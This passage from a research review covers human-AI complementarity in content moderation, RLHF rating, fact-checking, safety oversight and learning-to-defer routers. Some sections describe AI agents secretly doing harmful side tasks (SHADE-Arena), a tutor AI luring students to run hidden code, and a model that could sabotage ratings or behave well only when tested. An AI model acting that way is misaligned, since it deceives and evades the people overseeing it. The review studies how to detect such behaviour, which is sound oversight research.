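Lai and colleagues recruited 240 crowdworkers to write at least ten rules each for either Wikipedia or Reddit comments. Some wrote plain keyword rules without a model. The rest could search the comments and see the model's predictions, but not the correct labels. The researchers measured precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic.

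With the workers' rules, the model was more precise than it was alone on both sites. On Wikipedia comments, which resembled its training data, the combination also beat plain keyword rules. On Reddit it didn't. The model was so poor there that even when it reported only comments it rated at least 93% likely to be toxic, about two in five reports were false alarms. (Lai and colleagues had tried a version of the model on a live Reddit forum, and the moderators asked them to turn it off for this reason.)

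Some workers also saw a list of the words the model relied on most. On Reddit, these workers' rules were less precise as a set than the plain keyword rules. The list included a common swear word that Reddit users often write without hostility, and many workers adopted it as a rule.

The study left out toxic comments that no rule covered, so it doesn't measure how much abuse the rules missed. The workers also had no special knowledge of either community, so real moderators might do better. But a rule's quality depends on how well its author understands the comments. Someone who misreads a dialect will mistake the model's false alarms for correct flags and write a rule that lets them continue.

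### Posts that nobody labels

The studies so far use a fixed set of labelled posts. On a working platform, the labels come from reviewers, who label only the posts the router sends them. Researchers call this the selective-label problem. Lykouris and Weng analyse this problem together with the shortage of reviewers, as three linked decisions. When a post arrives, the platform decides whether to keep or remove it (classification) and whether to queue it for review (admission). Whenever a reviewer is free, the platform picks the next post from the queue (scheduling).

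According to Lykouris and Weng, platforms typically use two fixed thresholds, much as in decision referral for mammograms, and send reviewers only the posts that fall between them. The thresholds don't adjust to the length of the review queue, so on a busy day harmful posts may wait there until everyone who would see them already has. Lykouris and Weng's rule adds a post to the queue if the expected harm from a wrong automatic decision, totaled over the time the post would stay up, outweighs the number of similar posts already waiting.

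This works well if the platform knows how harmful each type of post tends to be. If it has to learn this from reviews, the usual approach is to be optimistic and assume that reviewing an unfamiliar type could prevent as much harm as is plausible. Lykouris and Weng show how that can fail, with an example in which half of all text posts and 95% of videos are harmful:

1. Text posts arrive first and fill the queue. An automatic decision on a text post is a coin flip, with an expected loss of 0.5 for each period the post is up.
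2. Videos start to arrive. The platform has no labels for them, and by default it keeps what it knows nothing about.
3. The platform assumes the largest possible loss for a video, 1 per period. But people stop watching a video after 1/96 of the time that a text post stays in circulation. Over its lifetime, a video therefore counts for about 0.01, and a text post for 0.5.
4. The platform lets far more text posts than videos into the queue. Reviewers always take the next post from the longer line, which is always text.
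5. No reviewer ever labels a video, so the platform's estimate for videos never changes. Every video stays up, including the 95% that are harmful.

A handful of labels would have shown that the platform should remove videos by default. Reviewing one video does little to improve the decision on that video, but it improves the decision on every later one, and the optimistic rule doesn't count that benefit. A platform that removes posts by default could, in the same way, remove a whole category of mostly harmless posts. If the platform measured errors only on reviewed posts, it wouldn't notice the problem with videos, because it wouldn't have reviewed any.

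Lykouris and Weng's solution is a second queue that holds one post at a time. A post enters this queue if the platform can't yet tell whether posts of its type are harmful on average, and reviewers take that post before any other. Once the platform has enough labels to tell, it stops sending that type to the second queue. Lykouris and Weng prove that the loss under this rule comes close to the best achievable over a long enough period. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, reviewers using the optimistic rule alone saw no videos.

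The proof assumes that a reviewer always recognises how harmful a post is. If reviewers misjudged posts in a particular dialect, the second queue would give the model wrong labels, and each review would make the platform more certain of them.

Complementary training has a selective-label problem. If a router sends moderators only the posts the model is uncertain about, the platform has no evidence of how they would handle the rest. The platform could get that evidence by also sending moderators a small random sample of all posts and having a specialist panel judge the same sample.

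### What platforms do with reviewers' decisions

Lykouris and Weng quote a 2022 statement in which Meta, Facebook's parent company, says of its reviewers' decisions that "we use that information to train our technology". Taken at face value, this is close to the opposite of complementary training. A model trained with reviewers' decisions as the ground truth learns their blind spots too. Training it to compensate for them would require a separate source of truth, such as an expert panel or decisions overturned on appeal. None of the moderation studies here describes a platform that does this.

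Recent industry work concentrates on predicting the model's errors. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), Bachar, Levi and colleagues, most of them at the company Zefr, use a large language model as the moderator and a small second model to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. The second model bases its estimate on the probabilities behind the answer and the language model's stated confidence. If the estimate is too low, the post goes to a person. The researchers report that this method balances accuracy and cost better than existing measures of uncertainty. Asking the language model to reason step by step before answering made it overconfident.

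The language model can also label the evidence inconclusive or the policy unclear. A post with inconclusive evidence goes to a senior reviewer, while an unclear policy is a reason to rewrite it. This makes sense when the ground truth is disputed, because a reviewer can't be expected to settle a question that the policy leaves open.

The cost calculation is less convincing because it counts the same loss twice. Bachar and colleagues put the cost of a review at about 64% of the loss from an undetected mistake, so even if reviewers are always right, a review is worthwhile only when the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. But their formula includes both a loss for every mistake that gets through and a credit for every mistake caught. This halves the break-even point to 32%, so the system sends reviewers more posts than its own cost estimates justify.

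The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. A single figure for English doesn't show whether the tools have a high rate of false alarms in one dialect. These figures also exclude moderators' mistakes. To find mistakes that the model and moderators both tend to make, a platform would need people who know the dialect to check a random sample of posts, including those the model handled without a moderator.

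## Reviewing AI output: fact-checking and safety judgements

Raters judge what AI models write, whereas moderators judge what people write, and developers use the raters' verdicts to train the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, raters compare several answers to the same question. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

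Training on human ratings relies on people finding it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one. If raters regularly overlook some kind of bug, training does nothing to discourage it. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes how this problem grows as chatbots improve, because the remaining mistakes are harder for raters to spot. Research on giving raters help from a model is called scalable or amplified oversight.

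### A critic for computer code

An early test of this idea at OpenAI was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and ChatGPT's answer and comments on suspected bugs. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it as follows:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The instructions asked for bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
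2. The same contractors ranked several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it.
3. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and RLHF trained the critic to score well on it.
4. When the finished critic reviewed code, a search chose among 28 samples, using the reward model's score plus an adjustable bonus for each comment. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also reported more that didn't exist.

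The human reviewers in the comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT still caught far more of the inserted bugs than they did, and other contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

In the team condition, reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Raters preferred the team's critiques to those of unaided reviewers more than 60% of the time. The team caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones.

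So people helped by removing the critic's false alarms, much as pathologists did with LYNA's outlines on lymph-node slides, but they did not improve on the critic at finding bugs. Whether this counts as complementarity depends on how much a false alarm matters. OpenAI acknowledges that imaginary bugs sometimes led raters to make mistakes.

CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, which is close to using it to catch what reviewers miss. But its training targeted inserted bugs that an earlier critic had missed. Some of these would probably get past raters too, since people also found them hard, but a critic trained to complement its reviewers would concentrate on the bugs that those reviewers miss.

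### Fact-checking with a router

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind combined people and AI more successfully in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The task was to decide whether a single sentence from an answer by Gemini, the company's chatbot, was accurate. The test set had 1,918 sentences, and the ground truth was the majority verdict of three raters specially trained in fact-checking.

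The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotes as evidence, explained what they implied about each claim and gave an overall verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. The most common verdict became its answer, and the share of usable outputs with that verdict became its confidence. If 20 of 33 usable outputs had the verdict "accurate", the answer was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

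The 475 raters in the first round were online workers with no special training in fact-checking. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among those who rated the same sentence was right more often. The router used the AI's answer if the AI's confidence was above 62% and the raters' majority vote otherwise.

| Who decides | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 uncertain sentences |
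|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Raters alone (majority vote) | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI and raters, with the router | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The raters were nearly 11 points more accurate than the AI on the 280 uncertain sentences, which amounts to about 30 more correct verdicts, or 1.6% of the full set. The router worked because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and the raters' accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences the AI was unsure about. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences, but a range of other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone.

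### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments, each with a separate group of about 72 raters, to test whether the AI could also help raters with the sentences it was unsure about, even though it was worse at judging them. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and the last saw a "debate", which paired an AI argument that the sentence was accurate with another that it was not.

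Of the forms of help tested, only showing raters the search results and selected quotes, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy. The table compares individual raters' scores on the 280 uncertain sentences with this help, with no help, and with a fuller version of the AI's output.

| What raters saw | All | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
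| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other figures) |

The fuller output was most helpful when the AI was right and most harmful when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out. Adding the AI's confidence did not prevent the harm. Showing only the overall verdict and confidence, without reasons, also made raters significantly worse when the AI was wrong.

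Neither search results without selected quotes nor the debate made a significant difference, whether the AI was right or wrong. Raters in the debate condition had twice as much text to read as those in any other condition, and may have ignored it.

Quotes may work better than verdicts because they give raters information they didn't have. A quote from a website can help a rater even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, the AI gave radiologists a second opinion on an image they could already see.

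Offering raters money for accuracy did not stop them from following the AI's wrong verdicts. Some groups could double their hourly pay by being right on at least 80% of sentences, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse when the AI was wrong. A general bonus for accuracy hadn't helped the radiologists either.

### Practice overtakes the assistant

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with search results and quotes, enough for a majority vote on each sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences. With the AI deciding the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%.

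The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may be due more to practice than to the quotes. The 89.3% came from the first round, whereas the later round was open to people who had taken part in earlier ones. In a further round with the same pool of raters, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Combined with the AI, these practised raters reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotes. The ten-group experiment is better evidence that quotes helped less practised raters, because its groups worked at the same time and did not share members.

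The fuller output, which showed the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered practised raters' accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity is a "moving target" and that assistance has to change as raters improve.

The router mattered more than any form of assistance. When raters judged every sentence, they did worse than the AI alone, even with assistance. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, which found that people rarely improve the accuracy of an AI that outperforms them.

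### From fact-checking to deception

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this success extends to other kinds of oversight. They gathered 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering graduate-level science, long reading passages, web searches and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving its user. The raters were about 420 online workers, and the AI was GPT-5-mini.

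On the 952 questions used to test the routers, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. The best routers reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, or about four questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

This was partly because there was less to gain. The AI was wrong and the raters right on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect router could have added only about nine points. The routers captured very little of that because the AI's confidence poorly predicted which questions needed human help. On the deception tasks, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

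One of these tasks, SHADE-Arena, uses records of an AI agent doing office work, such as organising emails, while in some cases secretly carrying out a harmful second task. GPT-5-mini misjudged about 40% of these records but remained confident. Calibration can't fix this, because although it can lower a confidence score of 95% to a more accurate 60%, if right and wrong answers have the same scores before calibration, they will still have the same scores afterwards.

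The raters and the AI seemed to notice different things. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor tries to get its student to click a suspicious link, run hidden code or find someone's email address. Raters were better at recognising social manipulation, and GPT-5-mini was better at recognising technical threats. A router that could tell these cases apart could use the difference to decide whether a rater or the AI should judge each one.

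Xu and colleagues also tried two forms of assistance on the questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, raters saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement was on questions the AI got right, where raters gained 17.4 points. On questions it got wrong, their 5.3-point gain was not statistically significant.

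In the second, the AI split each question into an average of nearly nine smaller ones and asked raters for help with those it was unsure about. This seemed to help with long reading passages, but the evidence comes from only 16 questions. On the deception tasks, the final answer was wrong for all 17 conversations. The AI's smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none were about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. When an AI chooses which questions people see, they can miss the same problems it does.

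### Opportunity and risk

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a larger study focused on safety. Rishub Jain led both this project and Xu's, so the three studies are not fully independent. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The items asked whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user would prefer. Three raters judged each item under each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer.

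The study defines two quantities that determine how much a router can gain:

Ω = P(raters right and AI wrong)

R = P(raters wrong and AI right)

Ω is the opportunity, the share of items on which switching from the AI's answer to the raters' would correct a mistake. R is the risk, the share on which switching would introduce one. For unaided raters and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the items divide like this:

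| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters right** | 49.8% | 12.7% (Ω) |
| **Raters wrong** | 15.5% (R) | 22.0% |

The AI and the raters are both right on 49.8% of items, only the AI is right on 15.5%, and only the raters are right on 12.7%. The AI's accuracy is therefore 49.8 + 15.5 = 65.3%, and the raters' is 49.8 + 12.7 = 62.5%. A perfect router fails only when both are wrong, so its accuracy, the oracle ceiling, is 49.8 + 15.5 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

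The ceiling is therefore higher than the AI's accuracy by exactly Ω, and higher than the raters' accuracy by exactly R. A perfect router's gain over the better of the two is the smaller of these differences:

gain = min(Ω, R)

Here that is 12.7 points.

A real router sends raters only a share s of the opportunity cases, and also sends them a share t of the risk cases by mistake. It changes the AI's accuracy by

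s · Ω − t · R

If s were 70% and t were 40%, the team would gain 8.9 − 6.2 = 2.7 points. If the router couldn't distinguish the two kinds of case, so that both shares were 50%, the team would lose 1.4 points.

Even when raters and a model are equally accurate, the opportunity depends on how much their errors overlap. If the raters' and Sonnet's errors were independent, raters would be right on 62.5% of the 34.7% of items that Sonnet got wrong, for an opportunity of 21.7%. The actual opportunity is 12.7% because both tend to fail on the same hard items.

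Sonnet's errors overlap even more with those of another AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On the test items, Gemini and the unaided raters were almost equally accurate, at 64.9% and 64.6%, but pairing Sonnet with Gemini gave a ceiling of 74.9%, while pairing it with the raters gave 79.1%. This is good evidence that people can make better partners for a model than another model of similar accuracy.

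The size of the opportunity partly reflects how Shi and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only tasks on which an AI scored below 70% in screening, so that people would have something to correct. Ω cannot exceed the AI's error rate. On some of the tasks they rejected, including one on detecting hidden backdoors in code, the AI was already right about 96% of the time, so a perfect router could have added at most about four points.

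### How assistance used up the opportunity

Shi and colleagues also tested two forms of assistance. One showed raters Sonnet's three most likely answers, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order and without confidence scores, to discourage raters from simply following the AI. Some of the figures in the table were calculated from the published ones.

| | Unaided raters | Raters who saw three answers |
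|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Accuracy when Sonnet was right | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy when Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Opportunity, Ω | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Oracle ceiling | 78.0% | 72.4% |

The raters corrected far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes, and the best accuracy the team could reach fell by 5.6 points. The raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, so measuring only that would have missed both effects.

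The other form of assistance used Gemini to split each item into subtasks. Raters' overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain subtasks to raters, but on a set of questions about different cultures it filled in 96% of them itself, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

Listing the correct answer as an alternative did little to help. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deceptive-message task and 16% of the time on the preferred-reply task.

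One item on the deceptive-message task involved an AI trading agent that bought shares after receiving insider tips. It told its manager that it had not acted on the tips directly but had considered them in its decision. The ground-truth label was "not deceptive" because the agent had disclosed the tips, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's list gave a rationale for each answer, and all three raters who saw it called the message deceptive, although they were less confident than the unaided raters. A router would have sent this item to people because Sonnet's confidence was low. Unaided raters would then have corrected the mistake, but assisted raters would not have.

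Both forms of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently. On factual questions that needed a web search, the three-answer list lowered accuracy by 26 points, probably in part because the assistant could not search. Different people took part in each condition, and there is no record that Shi and colleagues assigned them at random, so some of these differences may come from the raters rather than the assistance.

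Nobody in this study saw evidence without a verdict, the only format that had clearly worked for Jain and colleagues. Shi and colleagues call that format a promising starting point and recommend testing it on the AI's confident mistakes, which a router based on confidence may never send to people.

### Why the routers failed

Shi and colleagues evaluated routers in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of AI with raters. On average, the best router for each combination was 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the AI and the raters. Even that estimate favors the routers, because they picked the best router after seeing the test results.

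A few routers did slightly better. One that chose whichever side was more confident raised accuracy across all test items from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%, still far below the ceiling of 79.1%.

The main problem was that the AI was often wrong with high confidence. On instructions that would have been unsafe for a household robot, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer in all five samples. The raters were right on 39 of these items, but the router never used their answers because it kept the AI's answer whenever all five samples agreed. Across the three tasks on unsafe instructions, deceptive messages and sabotage, several routers all missed the same corrections, about 59% of those available, compared with 3% to 4% on the other five tasks.

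Low confidence was not a reliable signal either, because an item that is hard for the AI may be just as hard for people. When Sonnet's answers were split on the questions about different cultures, the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong 33 times, and the reverse happened 17 times. On reasoning puzzles, only the raters were right 11 times, and only Sonnet was right 17 times.

Confidence among the human raters also caused errors. On some logic puzzles, two of the three raters agreed that the answer was "unknown", and because they agreed, the router chose their answer over that of an AI that was less consistent but correct.

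Because these signals were weak, some routers almost never used the raters' answers. One that compared Gemini's confidence with a fixed threshold used them on only 54 of 3,163 items. Another always chose Gemini and missed all 418 corrections the raters could have made.

Routing by the content of the question did not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues gave a language model written rules for when to ask people, based on patterns in Xu and colleagues' data. It found more of the corrections that raters could make, but also overruled more of the AI's correct answers. On average it was about one point less accurate than the AI alone, though the difference could be due to chance. Rules describing where people had an advantage in one set of tasks apparently didn't carry over to the next.

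### Training the assistant as well as the router

In all of these studies, people either received help from an AI or had their answers combined with its own. None of the studies trained the assistant on its raters' errors. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker learned from human demonstrations of good fact-checking, and Xu's and Shi's teams used existing models with new instructions.

Shi and colleagues came closest by training a router on records of who had been right. The router used the internal activity of a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to predict from the question alone whether people would do better. On the set that included the reasoning puzzles, the router scored 44.1%, compared with 40.3% for Qwen and 39.9% for the raters. But across all the tasks, it did not consistently beat the better of the two, and it sent 96% of questions to people. They left Qwen itself unchanged, so the training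 was staged rather than joint.

The next step would be to train the assistant itself. Since raters never see a fact-checker's confident mistakes, it could be trained to report lower confidence on the kinds of items where people tend to correct it, even if its own accuracy stayed the same. An assistant that shows only evidence could be trained to find quotes that move raters from wrong answers to right ones. The training data would have to include raters' answers from before they saw any help, because help makes their errors more like the AI's.

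### Will people still be needed?

Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved even if AI raters become more accurate overall. AI ability is uneven, so people may still do better on some kinds of cases. People and AI together may also be harder to fool, since a trick that works on one may not work on the other. A sufficiently capable AI might deliberately sabotage the ratings, and institutions have much more experience guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest AI. Finally, people are the source of information about human values, which change.

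The opposing view is that human judgement is a poor foundation, because people are inconsistent and their conclusions depend on a question's framing or what they happen to have read. An AI that was good at predicting people could work out what a committee of reviewers would decide and treat that prediction as feedback. If the prediction were accurate, convening the real committee would add nothing, and a real committee might be easier for an AI to manipulate than a predicted one. On this view, researchers should look for an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement, rather than try to make raters more accurate.

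Somebody still has to check an AI's predictions of human decisions against what real people decide. They would need to repeat the check as values change, and to allow for an AI that behaves well during tests and differently afterwards. This is a good argument for occasional human checks, but it doesn't show that people need to rate answers every day.

For questions of fact, the case for routine human review depends mostly on Ω, which is bound to shrink as models make fewer mistakes. Sabotage is a different worry, because an AI that is nearly always right could still choose when to be wrong. A reviewer less accurate than the AI might catch that, but only by judging independently. The raters who saw Sonnet's answers lost much of that independence, even though nothing was trying to deceive them.

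The opportunity will also become harder to measure. Jain and colleagues expect that as AI raters approach expert level, ground truth better than the AI's own verdict will be harder to obtain. Without it, nobody will be able to tell whether a disagreement between a person and the AI belongs to Ω or to R.

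## When the reviewer or the model changes after training

Complementary training fits a model to reviewers as they were when developers collected the training data. Reviewers later leave, get tired or improve with practice, as the raters who checked Gemini's answers did. They may also lose skill by relying on the model. Developers replace the model too. Any of these changes can bring back errors that the original pairing had prevented.

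Suppose the reviewer in the thousand-case example leaves, and the replacement is right on 80% of routine cases and 90% of subtle ones. Model B, the specialist, has the same accuracy on each type.

| Who decides, with the new reviewer | Routine cases right (of 800) | Subtle cases right (of 200) | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reviewer alone | 640 | 180 | 82.0% |
| Old routing: reviewer on routine, Model A on subtle | 640 | 150 | 79.0% |
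| Old routing: reviewer on routine, Model B on subtle | 640 | 180 | 82.0% |
| New routing: Model A on routine, reviewer on subtle | 768 | 180 | 94.8% |
| New routing: Model B on routine, reviewer on subtle | 640 | 180 | 82.0% |

Routing by case type can't get the team with B above 82.0%, because B and the reviewer are now equally good at each type, so the reviewer no longer makes up for B's weakness on routine cases. Model A, trained for its own accuracy, does slightly worse than B under the old routing but reaches 94.8% once the router swaps which type goes to the model and which to the reviewer.

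The hospital might not notice the problem with B for some time. B still decides the subtle cases and is still right on 90% of them, so checking the model's decisions would not reveal it. Comparing the reviewer's routine answers with B's wouldn't help much either. If these are yes-or-no questions and errors are independent, the two disagree on 256 routine cases, and the reviewer is wrong on only half of those. Model A would disagree with the reviewer on about 179 routine cases, and the reviewer would be wrong on 154 of them. A is therefore a good check on the second reviewer, even though its accuracy on routine cases added nothing to the first team.

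### Fitting the router to someone new

Real replacements are rarely such perfect opposites. Radiologists at one hospital have had similar training, and *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) uses such similarities to build a router that can handle reviewers it was not trained on. The router receives the new case and a context set, a small collection of cases that the current reviewer has already judged, with the right answers. A radiologist could provide one by diagnosing a few old scans before a shift. One version gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, so it can defer to a generally weak reviewer on the kinds of cases they judge well.

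One simulation compared this adaptive router with one fitted to the average reviewer. The router fitted to the average made the same choices whether the reviewer was right 1% or 95% of the time. The adaptive router sent no cases to the 1% reviewer, and sent the 95% reviewer every case from a group on which the model did no better than chance. In tests on photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, also with simulated reviewers, the adaptive router's advantage shrank as the reviewers' strengths became more alike.

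In the main version of this method, the context set affects only the router, so the model's answers stay the same whoever is reviewing. In the example, such a router could raise the team with A from 79.0% to 94.8%, but the team with B would stay at 82.0%. When the context set was missing, the router assigned nearly 99% of cases to the model. Tailor and colleagues consider this a safe default, but it would be a poor one for a model like B, which needs someone else to handle the routine cases.

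Learning how reviewers differ also takes a lot of answers from many reviewers. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) fills in missing answers much as Mozannar and Sontag did, but it uses a single network to predict from a few examples whether any given reviewer will be right about a new image.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs, with simulated reviewers who were always right on some classes and always wrong on the rest. Half of the reviewers were new to the system. When each reviewer knew eight classes and had supplied 100 real answers, the adaptive team was right on about 89% of images. A router trained on all the reviewers' pooled answers reached 85.8%, and the model alone reached 76.3%. The next table shows how the result depends on the reviewers' ability, in percentage points above or below the model alone.

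| Classes each reviewer knows | Pooled router | Adaptive router | Adaptive router, weighting similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −11.8 | −0.9 | −3.6 |
| 5 | −3.8 | +4.4 | +4.9 |
| 8 | +9.3 | +12.9 | +12.7 |

Knowing the reviewer matters most when the reviewer is weak. The pooled router kept deferring to people who were usually wrong. The adaptive routers avoided most of the resulting loss but still did slightly worse than using no reviewer. Like Charusaie and colleagues' algorithm, the method needs reviewers whose mistakes follow a consistent pattern. Ramgolam and colleagues also warn that noise in the first few answers can badly hurt its performance.

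Adaptive routers can also fail with a reviewer unlike any they trained on. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* attributes this to shortcuts that routers learn about particular classes, such as predicting that anyone who is good with cats is also good with dogs. Its own router receives only the model's confidence in its top answer and an estimate of the reviewer's skill at that class, without the class's identity. This worked better with unfamiliar reviewers, including in a test with real annotators.

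*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) assigns cases to reviewers without training a router. It measures the model's uncertainty, gives each reviewer a short assessment and sends ambiguous cases to whoever seems best suited to them. A new reviewer only needs to be assessed. When data were scarce, this method could match or beat trained routers with up to 91.3% fewer answers from reviewers.

### Tired reviewers

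A reviewer's performance can change within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's router accounts for how far into a session the reviewer is and whether the reviewer's recent answers were right.

They tested it on sequences of 50 photographs, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Team accuracy was 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%, compared with 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% for a router that did not take time into account. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

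Most of the gain remained even when the router received no feedback on the reviewer's answers, because it had learned when accuracy usually drops during a session. Feedback helped more when the reviewer didn't follow that pattern. In another test, on chest X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the larger gains in that test don't indicate what a hospital could expect.

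Such a router needs a running record of each reviewer's mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use these records to monitor individual workers. A router that wrongly rates a reviewer as unreliable also sends them fewer cases, which reduces human oversight just when the model may be making errors.

### When a better model makes the team worse

An update can lower team accuracy even if the new model is more accurate. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose model is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a model that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor accepts some of those mistakes.

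They tested the idea with online workers in a game about spotting defective boxes. An assistant called Marvin was right on 80% of boxes. Workers who accepted its answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if wrong. They could instead work out the answer themselves, which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting every answer from Marvin would therefore have earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

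Halfway through the 150 boxes, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. In one group, Marvin now failed only on some of the boxes it had failed on before, such as small blue squares, and the workers did better. In another group, it started to fail on boxes it had previously got right. Those workers did worse than they would have with the old version, because they had to relearn its weaknesses.

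Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Ordinary retraining can produce low compatibility. They trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The larger dataset always produced a better model, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the usual log-loss:

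loss = L(new model) + λ · 1{old model was right} · L(new model)

A case that the old model got right therefore counts 1 + λ times in training. If λ is 1, a new mistake on such a case is penalized twice as heavily as a mistake the old model also made. In their tests, some extra compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but high compatibility could reduce it a lot. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) adapted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some.

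Compatibility can conflict with complementary training. If a hospital replaced Model A with Model B, and their errors were independent, B would get about 154 routine cases wrong that A had got right. The compatibility penalty would discourage this change. But the new errors do harm only if the reviewer had relied on A for routine cases, so a reviewer who had always judged those cases alone could switch to B safely. Bansal and colleagues also define a narrower kind of compatibility, which counts only the cases on which a particular user trusted the old model.

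### How routing changes the reviewer

The earlier routing simulations assumed that people judge a case the same way whether or not a model has passed it to them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021). The task was to decide whether a photograph from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The router referred about 1% of the photographs to people, which the researchers estimated would reduce the human work from 302 hours a month to at most 3.

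In the experiment, 198 online participants each judged 80 referred photographs, selected so that the model was right on half. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when told nothing about the model, and 61.9% when told only that it had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the deferral to mean the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder.

Showing the model's answer lowered accuracy overall. On photographs the model got wrong, participants who saw only its answer were right 41.9% of the time, against about 51% in the other conditions. Compared with giving participants no information, showing the model's answer lowered their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points when it was wrong and raised it by 5.1 when it was right. The gain was smaller because people already tended to agree with the model's correct answers. Bondi and colleagues expect these effects to vary with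 the task and the reviewer's expertise. For a similar task, the results support telling reviewers that the model has deferred but withholding its answer.

Routing also changes how often reviewers see what they are looking for. Roughly 30% of all the Serengeti photographs contained an animal, compared with 46% of those referred to reviewers. In breast cancer screening, a router that cleared 63% of examinations, as in Leibig and colleagues' simulation, would raise the cancer rate among the remaining women from about 6 to 16 per 1,000.

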